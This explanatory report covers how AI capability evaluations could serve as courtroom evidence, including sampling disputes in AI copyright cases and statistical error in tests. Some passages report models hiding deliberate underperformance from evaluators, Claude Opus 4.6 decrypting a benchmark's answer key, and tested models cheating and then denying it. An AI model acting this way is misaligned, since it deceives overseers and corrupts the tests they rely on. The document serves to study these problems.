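Evaluators can look for sandbagging in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but newer models need to write less of it. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model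 would need these abilities to hide a deliberate failure, but having them doesn't show that it has hidden one. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) identifies a theoretical limit on what failures can prove when a test asks a model to tell things apart. Suppose an evaluator shows a model pairs of programs and asks which one contains working attack code. If the evaluator asks enough questions, a model that can't tell the difference will eventually reveal this, but one that sees the difference can pretend not to. Good answers are therefore evidence of the ability, but bad answers are evidence that it is missing only if the model is cooperating. The paper concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

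*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. A plaintiff's expert who says that a model failed on purpose needs evidence specific to that model, such as a score that jumps after a small amount of training.

### Ways to estimate the gap

Further training is the most direct check, because it can overcome refusals and may reveal an ability the model was hiding. In the hacking example, a tester could fine-tune the model on 20 families of tasks and test it on the other 20. If its success rate on those other 20 rose from 30% to 50%, the original test would seem to have fallen at least 20 points short of what the model could do for an attacker able to train it the same way.

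If a model scores higher after further training, the training may have taught it something new rather than revealed an ability the original test missed. A jump after a few dozen examples suggests the model already had most of the ability, while slow improvement over many thousands looks more like learning, but there is no agreed dividing line. Training can also fail to reveal an existing ability if the examples are poor or the tester stops too soon. Outside experts may not be able to run this check without access to the model's weights or a training service.

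As a positive control for concealment, testers can practise on models in which other researchers have hidden an ability. AISI tested ten detection methods this way in December 2025. If a procedure found the hidden ability in each of 20 independently built models, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its detection rate would be 86%.

But the 86% would apply only to models that hide an ability in the same way. Concealment that developed during ordinary training might be much harder or much easier to find.

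A tester can try to forecast the effect of more effort by running the evaluation with larger and larger budgets. Suppose the tester uses a fresh set of 200 hacking tasks at each of four budgets, and the success rate rises from 12% to 30%. The table compares the results with two possible curves:

| Tokens per run | Observed | Straight line | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 12% | 12% |
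| 2 million | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 4 million | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| 8 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 16 million | not tested | 36% | 32% |
| 32 million | not tested | 42% | 32% |
| 64 million | not tested | 48% | 32% |

The straight line adds six points each time the budget doubles. On the other curve, the gain shrinks by two points with each doubling until it reaches zero. The observed results fit the straight line exactly, but chance could easily account for a two-point difference between sets of 200 tasks. At 64 million tokens, the two forecasts differ by 16 points.

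Even a curve that levels off as the budget grows is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit. An agent that lacks a tool or a piece of information may make no progress with extra time until somebody supplies it. If a developer shows a court a flat curve, the court learns what a larger budget would do in that setup, but a better setup might still raise the score.

After release, testers can compare their results with what users achieve. If a criminal uses a model to break into a system that resembles one it failed on in testing, the test underestimated the model. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence, because successful criminals rarely publish their methods and a developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Users may also succeed with tools that did not exist when the developer ran the test. And a skilled user may have done the difficult part themselves, so that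 the success is little evidence of what the model can do.

### Results that overstate ability

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Recognising a test can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, but this gain would not carry over to a real user's question, which has no answer key to find.

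*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in AISI's cheating study did not admit to cheating when asked, so asking a model is not a reliable way to find out whether it cheated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that elicitation can also inflate scores if the tester fits the setup too closely to the test items. Held-out tasks guard against this.

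Even a genuine success in a test can overstate the danger outside it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that completing a task is weak evidence of when a model would attempt it or whether its real surroundings would allow any harm. The same result can be too low for one purpose and too high for another, as in AISI's network test. For example, if a model solved 30% of the hacking tasks with its safeguards off, an attacker with better tools might reach 45%, while a customer using the public version might reach 5%.

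### Whether a documented effort is enough

Many evaluators aim to match the effort of a realistic attacker rather than find the model's absolute limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they justify this match, and gives one developer 75% on that criterion. In its framework, the developer lists techniques such as fine-tuning and says its testing effort should reflect the resources of the attackers it is worried about. It lost marks for not saying what those resources were or how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

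One argument for this approach is that most legal disputes don't depend on a model's absolute limit. If a lawsuit concerns a man with a laptop, a subscription and a few free evenings, an expert can give several testers of similar skill the same resources and report how many succeeded. The Network's guide also recommends recording every change to the setup, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An opposing expert could use that record to check whether the testers gave up too early.

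The opposing view is that no error rate can be stated for the claim that a model lacks an ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound, and that elicitation limits the risk only under strong assumptions. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

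The opposing view is right about the model's limit, even when testers document their effort. Testers can estimate an error rate for the narrower claim that people with stated resources would have found the ability, but only if they have positive controls that resemble the disputed model. Without those controls, the record of their effort shows only that they were careful.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose only one attacker in 100 would find a better setup that the testers missed. In a lawsuit over one randomly chosen attacker, the testers' result would hold 99% of the time. But if 300 people tried independently, there would be a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one would find the better setup, and that person could share it with everyone else. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have to plan for the chance that any of the 300 succeeds.

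## What have courts done with measurements of AI output?

Judges have little precedent for ruling on AI evaluations. When Baker and Hobart drafted the AI chapter of the federal judges' reference manual, published in 2025, they were not aware of any court that had applied the *Daubert* factors to AI. Some of the closest cases since then are copyright suits in which the parties argue over what a model outputs and how often. In one, a court used a statistical formula to decide how many user conversations an AI developer had to hand over. In another, a judge will soon hear a motion to exclude an expert who used ChatGPT to grade another model. Neither case involves a dangerous capability, but an expert testifying about hacking or weapons tests would face many of the same problems.

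### Sampling a rare event

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers allege that Anthropic trained Claude on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduces them for users. The publishers wanted to see what users had asked. Anthropic held hundreds of millions of records from the six months in question, each containing a prompt and Claude's reply. In March 2025 the federal court in Northern California ordered a "statistically significant" sample, but the two sides could not agree on how large the sample had to be.

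Anthropic relied on a standard formula for very large datasets, which Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, explained to the court:

n = Z²(1 − p) ÷ (p × E²)

Here n is the number of records needed, Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share of records in which a user asks for lyrics, and E is the margin of error as a fraction of p. Both sides used 0.006% for p, or 60 requests per million records, though nobody had drawn a pilot sample to measure it. Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, offered the figure as an extremely low assumption, and the publishers accepted it only for the sake of argument.

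They disagreed about E. Anthropic proposed 25% and the publishers 5%, and the court settled on about 11.3%:

| | Relative margin | Records the formula requires | Records proposed or ordered | Lyric requests expected | Margin around 60 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1.02 million | 1 million | 60 | 45 to 75 |
| Publishers | 5% | 25.6 million | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 57 to 63 |
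| Court | 11.3% | 5.01 million | 5 million | 300 | 53 to 67 |

Anthropic's and the court's figures match the formula. The publishers' sample of 24.5 million records is about a million short of what the formula requires for a 5% margin of error, and corresponds to a margin of 5.1%. Their expert may have adjusted for the size of the dataset, since a sample that includes a noticeable share of the records is slightly more precise than the formula implies. That adjustment would give 24.5 million if the dataset held about 570 million records.

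For a rare event, the relative margin of error is close to 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events found. With 300 lyric requests, the margin is 11.3%, and the other 4,999,700 records add almost nothing to precision. Halving the margin would take four times as many records.

Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) contains both sides' arguments. The publishers objected to using a single rate because they wanted to study many kinds of prompt, some much rarer than lyric requests in general, such as searches for their lyrics by Anthropic's own founder. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused "countless" users of asking for lyrics but were now treating such requests as if they were as rare as lightning strikes. It also argued that the extra precision did not justify reviewing so many records.

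Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the dispute in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). The publishers' expert had testified that a margin of error from 5% to 25% would be acceptable, and Chen had accepted 10% to 50%. The two ranges overlap from 10% to 25%, which corresponds to samples of 6.4 million down to 1 million records. The judge chose 11.3%, near the precise end of that overlap. That margin gives a sample of almost exactly five million records, so she may have started from the round number and worked back to the margin.

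The judge struck the paragraph in which Chen defended the 25% margin as widely accepted, because it contained a citation with a false title and false authors. The citation linked to a real article, but Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format it, and Claude had made up the title and authors. The judge wrote that the mistake undermined the overall credibility of Chen's declaration and was a factor in her conclusion.

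### What the sample could support

The order in *Concord* was a discovery ruling. Judge van Keulen weighed the publishers' need for the records against the burden on Anthropic, and did not decide whether an expert could base testimony on them under Rule 702. An expert who did would have to explain more than the 11.3% figure.

The order required half of the five million records to come from the 27 days up to the filing of the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it. Each half should contain about 150 lyric requests, so the margin of error for either period alone is 16%. An expert who pooled the halves would give the first 27 days far too much weight. Suppose the rate was 90 per million before the lawsuit and 50 after it. The pooled sample would show 70, but if users sent the same number of prompts every day, the rate for the whole six months would be about 56. Weighting the halves correctly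 removes the bias, but it raises the margin to about 14% even if the rate never changed.

The expert also has to find the requests. A grader that wrongly flagged one record in 1,000 would produce about 5,000 false alarms alongside some 300 real requests, so people would have to read every record it flagged.

The formula assumes a random sample, which the publishers' expert would have because Anthropic's computers can draw one from a complete list of records. It does not matter that one user may have asked for twenty songs, as long as every record has the same chance of selection. Someone testing a model for hacking ability can't draw a sample this way, because nobody has a complete list of possible hacking tasks.

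A court could order the same kind of sample in a case about dangerous requests. If reviewers read a simple random sample of five million conversations and found no working instructions for a nerve agent, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 0.6 per million, compared with 5,700 per million after 520 test prompts with no failures. But the lower limit would apply only to the requests users made in that period, with the safeguards then in force. It would be weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker, who might not appear in the logs.

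### Prompts that failed

Judge van Keulen also decided a dispute that could matter more for red-teaming. Before suing, the publishers and their agents had tested prompts on Claude. They turned over 4,659 records, which they said were all they had relied on. Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that the successful prompts would not show that Claude readily produces lyrics if each had required hundreds of failed attempts.

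The judge refused, following an earlier ruling in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. She treated the undisclosed prompts as attorney work product because prompts that lawyers write can reveal how they think about the case. The publishers had given up some of this protection by using their best results, but they presented those results in the complaint only as examples. She left Anthropic free to ask later for specific facts behind specific claims or opinions.

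Suppose a plaintiff's lawyers try 1,000 prompts and get a correct nerve-agent recipe from three. Nobody can calculate the success rate without knowing about the 997 failures, and under this ruling the developer might not be able to get records of them. A developer's lawyers could presumably claim the same protection for harmful outputs they found while preparing a defence.

The protection is weaker once an expert testifies. Baker and Hobart explain that the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require an expert's report to include the "facts or data considered by the witness". An expert who ran all 1,000 prompts would therefore have to disclose the failures. The lawyers could run the prompts themselves and give the expert only the three recipes, but the expert would then have no basis for testifying about how often the model produces one.

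### The formula in the OpenAI cases

The *Concord* calculation soon came up in a New York case in which news organizations and authors are suing OpenAI. The judge had wondered whether people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their conversations, which would make the remaining records misleading. OpenAI's draft *Proposed Order re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York provided for two samples of five million records each, one from all conversations and one that left out deleted and temporary ones. OpenAI would search both samples for terms such as "paywall" and the newspapers' names, and compare the number of hits.

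OpenAI took the sample size directly from *Concord*, but that calculation was for estimating a single rate, and an estimate of the difference between two samples is less precise. If a search term appeared in 60 records per million, the margin of error on the difference would be 16% of that rate, compared with 11.3% for a single sample. Five million records in each sample might still be enough, depending on how large a difference would matter to the case, which the formula doesn't show.

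OpenAI's use of *Concord* later counted against it. In her *Order* of November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang directed the company to give the news organizations 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. She observed that OpenAI had consistently relied on "Cochran's Formula" from *Concord* to support its earlier sampling plans. The company had not explained why she should ignore a later *Concord* order that made Anthropic hand over all five million records. OpenAI unsuccessfully asked her to reconsider, then took its objections to the district judge in a *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

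By September 2026 OpenAI was defending itself with a count of verbatim reproductions in 20 million logs. It found 24, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That is 1.2 per million logs, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8 if the logs are a random sample. The interval does not account for reproductions that the search missed, and the count depends on how long a passage had to be for OpenAI to treat it as a reproduction. The publishers emphasized the 10.8 million articles they say were taken. Even a precise rate of copying in ChatGPT's answers would not settle a dispute about what OpenAI copied to train the model.

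### A language model as the grader

In the *Mosaic LLM* litigation, also in Northern California, the parties disagree about a measurement tool. Authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML, which has admitted downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books. One of the authors' experts used one language model to help test whether another had memorized the authors' works and styles, and concluded that it had.

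The defendants want the judge to exclude the witness. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) summarizes their argument that language models have limitations and that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its answers does not make someone an expert. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' response that he is an expert in training and using language models, that he easily meets a low standard for admissibility, and that relying on a language model for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion.

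A well-qualified expert can still use a poor instrument, and the authors' "low bar" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. The general limitations of language models don't prove the defendants' case either, because LLM judges vary widely in accuracy. The judge would learn more from a hand-checked sample of ChatGPT's verdicts, with misses and false alarms counted separately.

That check would be easier for some of the expert's conclusions than for others. A claim of verbatim memorization has a known right answer because a program can compare the model's output with a book's text word for word. Careful readers could disagree about whether a passage is in an author's style, so there is no known right answer to check a claim that the model memorized that style. A judge could reasonably admit the expert's opinion on works and exclude the opinion on style.

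Judge Charles Breyer has not yet held the hearing. He moved it from October 30 to December 18, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* still listed the move as the latest development at the start of December.

Earlier decisions about experts who used AI offer only limited guidance for *Mosaic*. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes one court that required lawyers to disclose AI use in expert evidence and wanted a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who had used a language model to double-check his work. An expert who only double-checks with a language model can usually defend the opinion without it,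 but the authors' expert in *Mosaic* may find that harder if ChatGPT's verdicts are the main evidence of memorization.

### The judges' reference manual

Baker and Hobart discuss each *Daubert* factor mostly in terms of systems whose output is itself the evidence, such as facial recognition. An LLM judge is such a system, but the model under test is not, because its output is what the expert is measuring. If a model gets the chemistry wrong in 40% of its answers, that is a finding about the model, and the evaluation used to measure it may have a much lower error rate.

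Under the testing factor, they advise the court to identify what it is examining, such as the algorithm, the training data or the whole system, and then choose a baseline for accuracy. Choosing a baseline is easiest in medicine, where a patient either has a tumour or does not. It is hardest for programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because prison may itself change what the person does, and nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. In an AI evaluation, an expert can confirm a successful attack much as a doctor confirms a tumour, but cannot confirm that a model is unable to succeed.

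The chapter gives judges questions to ask about error rates but no acceptable rate. The questions include whether the rate would be the same for the people on whom the system will be used as for a national population or "a more idealized lab database", and what biases might affect it. Baker and Hobart's example is the FBI's facial recognition system, which has a match rate of 86% when it can return at least fifty possible matches from state licence databases. That 86% is not the chance that any one of those faces belongs to the right person, and it would not apply to another country's population. A score from a hacking test that allows ten attempts per task needs a similar explanation of what it measures.

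They also doubt that peer review means much unless reviewers can see the algorithm, its weights and its data. They describe a program for diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays. Outside researchers found that it had been using a clue around the edge of the image that showed whether the X-ray came from a portable machine, which hospitals use for sicker patients. A reviewer who saw only the program's accuracy would have missed this, just as someone who sees only a model's score on a hacking test cannot tell whether the model found an answer key.

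Evaluators often have good reason to keep their tasks secret, since developers may train later models on published ones. Baker and Hobart's advice on trade secrets could apply here. They are sceptical of parties who refuse to disclose how a system works, and think a party offering a system's output should either disclose the material information, under a protective order if necessary, or lose the right to use that output. Under such an order, an opposing expert could examine the tasks, transcripts and grading instructions without making them public.

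### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules tried to address AI output more directly with its proposed Rule 707. The rule covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

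A human expert who draws a conclusion has to satisfy Rule 702, but a party might present a program's conclusion without calling anyone who could defend it, and the committee wanted to close that gap. Critics objected that judges could already deal with this under the existing rules, and that terms such as "machine-generated" and "simple scientific instruments" were too vague. Some feared that the rule would instead encourage parties to offer a program's output without an expert whom the other side could cross-examine. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal.

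Rule 707 would not have applied to an AI evaluation presented by a human expert, because Rule 702 already governs that testimony. Nor would it have resolved the dispute in *Mosaic*, where the authors have a witness and the defendants complain that he is repeating a machine's output. It would have mattered if, for example, a plaintiff offered a table of automated safety scores through an employee who could testify only that the program had run. The developer can still object to such a table under the existing rules by arguing that the scores are expert opinion without an expert, that the plaintiff has not shown the table is what the plaintiff claims it is, or that its scientific appearance would mislead the jury.

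## Can the errors be reported together, and would a court accept the report?

Most of the errors in the hacking example can be combined into a single interval. An LLM judge passed 30% of the runs. Correcting for its known mistakes gives 29.4%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 43%. The interval can't include the elicitation gap, so the expert has to describe that gap separately.

A federal court would probably admit testimony that reports this interval and its conditions. The testimony's usefulness depends on whether the party offering it wants to show that the model has a capability or lacks one.

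### Adding the variances

When sources of error are independent, their variances add. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this to AI tests under the name "total evaluation error", with methods from survey research and educational testing. The analyst divides the variance from each source by the number of times the tester sampled it, then adds the results:

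| Source of error | Variance | Number sampled | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families of tasks | 0.0486 | 40 | 0.00122 | 32.9% |
| Tasks within a family | 0.1014 | 200 | 0.00051 | 13.7% |
| Runs | 0.06 | 1,000 | 0.00006 | 1.6% |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.00160 | 43.3% |
| Estimates of the LLM judge's error rates | | 100 successes, 100 failures | 0.00031 | 8.5% |
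| Total | | | 0.00370 | 100% |

The correction for the LLM judge divides the total by 0.85², which gives a variance of 0.0051. The standard error is 7.2 points and the margin is 14.0.

If the expert had treated the tasks as unrelated and ignored wording and grading errors, the margin would have been 5.6 points, 60% smaller. In tests of safety and political ideology, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those from the full calculation. In simulations, the ordinary intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because they became narrower while the error from prompts and graders stayed the same.

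The same calculation shows which changes to the test would make the result more precise:

| Change to the test | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 points |
| Twice as many runs of each task | 14.0 points |
| Twice as many human labels | 13.7 points |
| Twice as many families of tasks | 12.2 points |
| Ten wordings instead of one | 11.0 points |
| More labels, families and wordings together | 8.0 points |

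Extra runs barely help because the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.15/0.21, or 0.71. This is not extreme, since *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for different models on a programming test. Similarly, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) argues that agreement between repeated runs of an LLM judge is evidence only about the prompt and model used in those runs.

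Wording contributes the largest share of the variance, but it is also the weakest part of the calculation because its standard deviation of four points is assumed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Messing found that average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The margin would be 10.8 points if the standard deviation on the hacking tasks were one point, and 19.3 if it were seven. The expert should report this range or, better, test several wordings.

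The LLM judge's share is small because security specialists labelled a sample of the outputs, so the expert could correct for the judge's mistakes. Without labels, the choice of grader could easily be the largest source of error. Messing had three LLM judges assess 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. Disagreement among the three accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. Using three graders and three versions of their instructions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

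More questions would not remove this error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of answers by chat models. When a single LLM judge scored each answer separately, its tendency to favour some models limited how reliable the comparison could be, however many questions the test contained. Having the judge choose between two answers nearly eliminated this problem, but a model then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A plaintiff who compares two products this way should show the LLM judge every pair of answers in both orders.

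Anand also describes a mistake that could embarrass an expert on cross-examination. The service that relayed requests to the graders at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which made the graders seem perfectly consistent. An expert who reports no variation between runs should be able to show that the runs took place.

### Why the elicitation gap is different

Every source of error in the table of variances can raise or lower the score, and a tester can estimate the size of its effect by sampling more tasks, runs, wordings or labels. A weak setup can only lower the score, and testers can't estimate by how much in the same way, because nobody can draw a random sample of the setups that future attackers will invent.

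If the expert guessed a standard deviation of 15 points for the gap and added it anyway, the interval would run from −3% to 62%, still centred on 29.4%. That would treat better tools as equally likely to raise or lower the model's best performance.

The lower end of the original interval is still useful. It gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 17.6% on the success rate under the test conditions. An attacker with the tester's setup, or a better one, could do at least that well. But the interval gives no upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve.

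### A statement the expert could defend

The expert might tell the court:

> I tested the March version of the model with its safeguards off, using the tools and time limit listed in my report. I estimate that it writes working attack code in 29% of attempts at tasks like these 200. The 95% interval, 15% to 43%, accounts for the choice of tasks, differences between runs, grader errors, and the wording of the instructions, for which I assumed a standard deviation of four points. I treated the tasks as a random sample and the specialists' labels as correct. A better setup might raise the rate, but I have not measured by how much. I did not test the version sold to customers.

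A plaintiff's lawyer might prefer to say "the model can hack into 30% of computer systems, give or take three points". That margin is calculated as if all 1,000 runs were independent, and it ignores wording and grading errors. The statement also extends a result from 200 exercises to computer systems in general and leaves out that the safeguards were off.

The developer's lawyer could overstate the same result by claiming "the model fails at least 57% of the time, whoever uses it". That claim treats 43% as the model's maximum success rate, but 43% is only the upper end of an estimate for one setup. Under Rule 702, a court could exclude either sentence and still admit the longer statement.

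### Standards the expert could cite

Professional guidelines helped STRmix gain acceptance in the Sixth Circuit. For AI testing, the guidelines are recent, and several are still drafts.

NIST published the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. According to Princeton University's comment, NIST recognizes variation from the model's random output and from the choice of test items, and warns that an analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment. NIST also advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual items and to qualify their claims. An expert could therefore follow much of this advice and still report an interval that omits wording, the largest source of error in the example.

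NIST's draft treats repeated runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make them a basic requirement, and objected to presenting a single run as proof that a model performs a task reliably. The draft covers automated tests but not human red-teaming.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has finished its first best-practice guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced on July 23. The network's members are government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. They had reached a preliminary consensus by February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). An expert could cite this as some evidence of general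 acceptance.

The network tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials of each item, calculate how many items they need where possible, and check LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It also tells them to keep full logs of the model's and the grader's outputs. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways or how much it helps people, or the interpretation of results. The hacking example is therefore outside its scope, although the network considers many of the practices suitable for agents too.

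The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers more of the problem. Developers who sign the safety and security chapter commit to evaluations with three qualities:

- *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A developer might show this with large samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated tests under different conditions.
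- *External validity* means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The developer might document how the test environment differs from real use.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about and test their safeguards under attack. But the code gives its ways of showing validity only as examples, so it doesn't strictly require a confidence interval, and it sets no acceptable error rate.

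The code's legal effect is limited even in Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a developer who follows the code is complying with the AI Act. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It does not bind American courts, though they could still treat it as evidence of good practice.

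Other guidance is even less settled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, is a draft on designing custom tests. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models the same month but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An expert can't ask a court to rely on that framework while it remains unreleased.

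Kaur reviewed nine documents about AI models and found that developers' published reports often don't contain enough information to check them against these standards. Nine documents are too few to give a rate for the whole industry. Research papers have similar gaps. Anand audited 628 papers, and the share that stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once was 16.7% by human coding and 20.0% by automated coding. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty. A lawyer could fairly argue that standards exist but the field doesn't consistently follow them.

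### A plaintiff with a reproduced harmful output

The federal rules and Supreme Court decisions discussed below are settled law. All claims about how judges would apply them to tests of dangerous capabilities, and how they would rule, are inferences.

Suppose an intruder shuts down a hospital's computers with code that a developer's model apparently wrote, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's expert runs the prompts recovered from the intruder's laptop through the same version of the model in 20 new sessions. In six of them, the model writes code that works on an isolated copy of the hospital's system.

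The case for admission is strong if the expert testifies only that this version can write such code. One genuine success is enough to show this, and other experts can run the code to check. Six successes in 20 give an exact 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54% for how often the model writes it, but only on these prompts.

The developer would object that lawyers paid for the test and that the expert may have left out failed attempts. The expert can answer by producing a log of every session. Using the intruder's own prompts also helps, because it shows that nobody searched for wording that would produce a good exhibit. If the hospital presents the test as a re-creation of the attack, settled law requires conditions substantially similar to the original ones. The expert would then need the same tools and safeguards as well as the same version.

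The developer's best challenge is that the intruder could have written or found the code without the model, which the 20 sessions don't address. A judge might admit the expert's testimony about what the model can do but exclude the opinion that it caused the attack, finding too great an analytical gap between the data and that opinion, as in *Joiner*.

An *uplift study* could supply the missing evidence. Researchers give people of similar skill the same task, some with the model and some with only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If ten of 20 people succeed with the model and three of 20 without it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. On November 24, 2026, NIST requested comments on draft guidance for such studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it will accept them through February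 22. Even a good uplift study would show only that the model helps people like the intruder. The hospital would still need evidence, such as chat logs, that it helped this particular intruder.

### A developer with a clean result

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model could not have helped the intruder. Before release, it hired a red team to test the product alongside 20 control models that had learned to write the same kind of code but had safeguards similar to the product's. The team didn't know which models were controls. It got working code from 18 of the controls and none from the product.

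The developer can offer something close to the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*. The red team missed two of 20 models that had the ability, so its false negative rate is 10%, with an exact 95% interval from 1% to 32%. The test also took place before the lawsuit, as part of ordinary product development. A court would probably admit testimony that this procedure usually finds the ability in models like the controls.

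The hospital could respond that an ability added for an experiment may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. A criminal might also have more time than the red team, and the developer could have run five campaigns and disclosed only the one that found nothing.

The developer can answer the last objection by producing all its test records. Answering the others requires limiting the opinion to what a team with these tools and this much time would have found in similar models. If the developer had no controls, a judge would have good grounds to exclude any opinion that the model lacks the ability.

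A clean test result is consistent with a real incident, because a model that rarely gives harmful output will usually pass a test of ordinary size.

The developer may have a better use for the same evidence in a negligence case, where the jury considers whether the developer took reasonable care. A serious test before release is relevant to that question even if it missed something. The expert would then give an opinion on the quality of the testing by the standards of the time. That opinion would help less in a strict liability claim, which depends more on the product than on the developer's conduct.

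### A regulator who claims that a threshold was crossed

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to add safeguards once a model can solve 20% of hacking tasks like those in the example. The model scores 29.4%, with an interval from 15% to 43%. The developer releases it without the extra safeguards, and a state attorney general sues.

The attorney general's expert can point out that the best estimate is well above the 20% threshold. Assuming every rate was equally likely before the test, there is now about a 90% chance that the true rate is above 20%. A better setup could only increase the model's best rate, so the elicitation gap doesn't weaken the claim. The developer would answer that the interval includes 20%, so the result could be due to chance.

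The text of Rule 702 doesn't require statistical significance, although its absence counted against one of the studies in *Joiner*. The state also has to prove most civil claims only on the balance of probabilities. But the 90% depends on the starting assumption and the guess about wording. It is also the probability that the model crossed the threshold. The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 concerns the reliability of the expert's method, so the 90% doesn't make an unreliable test admissible.

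Testing ten wordings instead of one would avoid much of this argument. If the average score stayed the same, the one-sided 95% lower limit would rise from 17.6% to 20.2%, just above the threshold.

A threshold stated in words would be harder to apply. Signatories of the EU code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a developer might promise to act when a model can "meaningfully help" a novice. No success rate corresponds directly to that phrase. The expert would do best to use the tests and interpretation that the developer adopted before the dispute. Under settled law, the developer's own published statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them against it.

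In a New York or Illinois state court, the expert might have to show that the method is generally accepted. The network's guidance would support repeated trials, confidence intervals and human checks on LLM judges, but would give little support to a red-team finding because the network excluded red-teaming.

### Tests that are hard to check or repeat

The Ninth Circuit prefers research done independently of litigation, but parties often have to test a model for the lawsuit. The expert can partly address this concern by *preregistering* the test, which means fixing the procedure and analysis before seeing any results. The network calls preregistration best practice. A federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, who could run a procedure both sides had reviewed.

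Some tests use secret questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that withholds its test data so that models can't memorize it. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text. An opposing expert still needs to know whether the questions are sound. A judge can order disclosure under a protective order, and would probably be reluctant to admit a score if the other side could not examine any of the questions.

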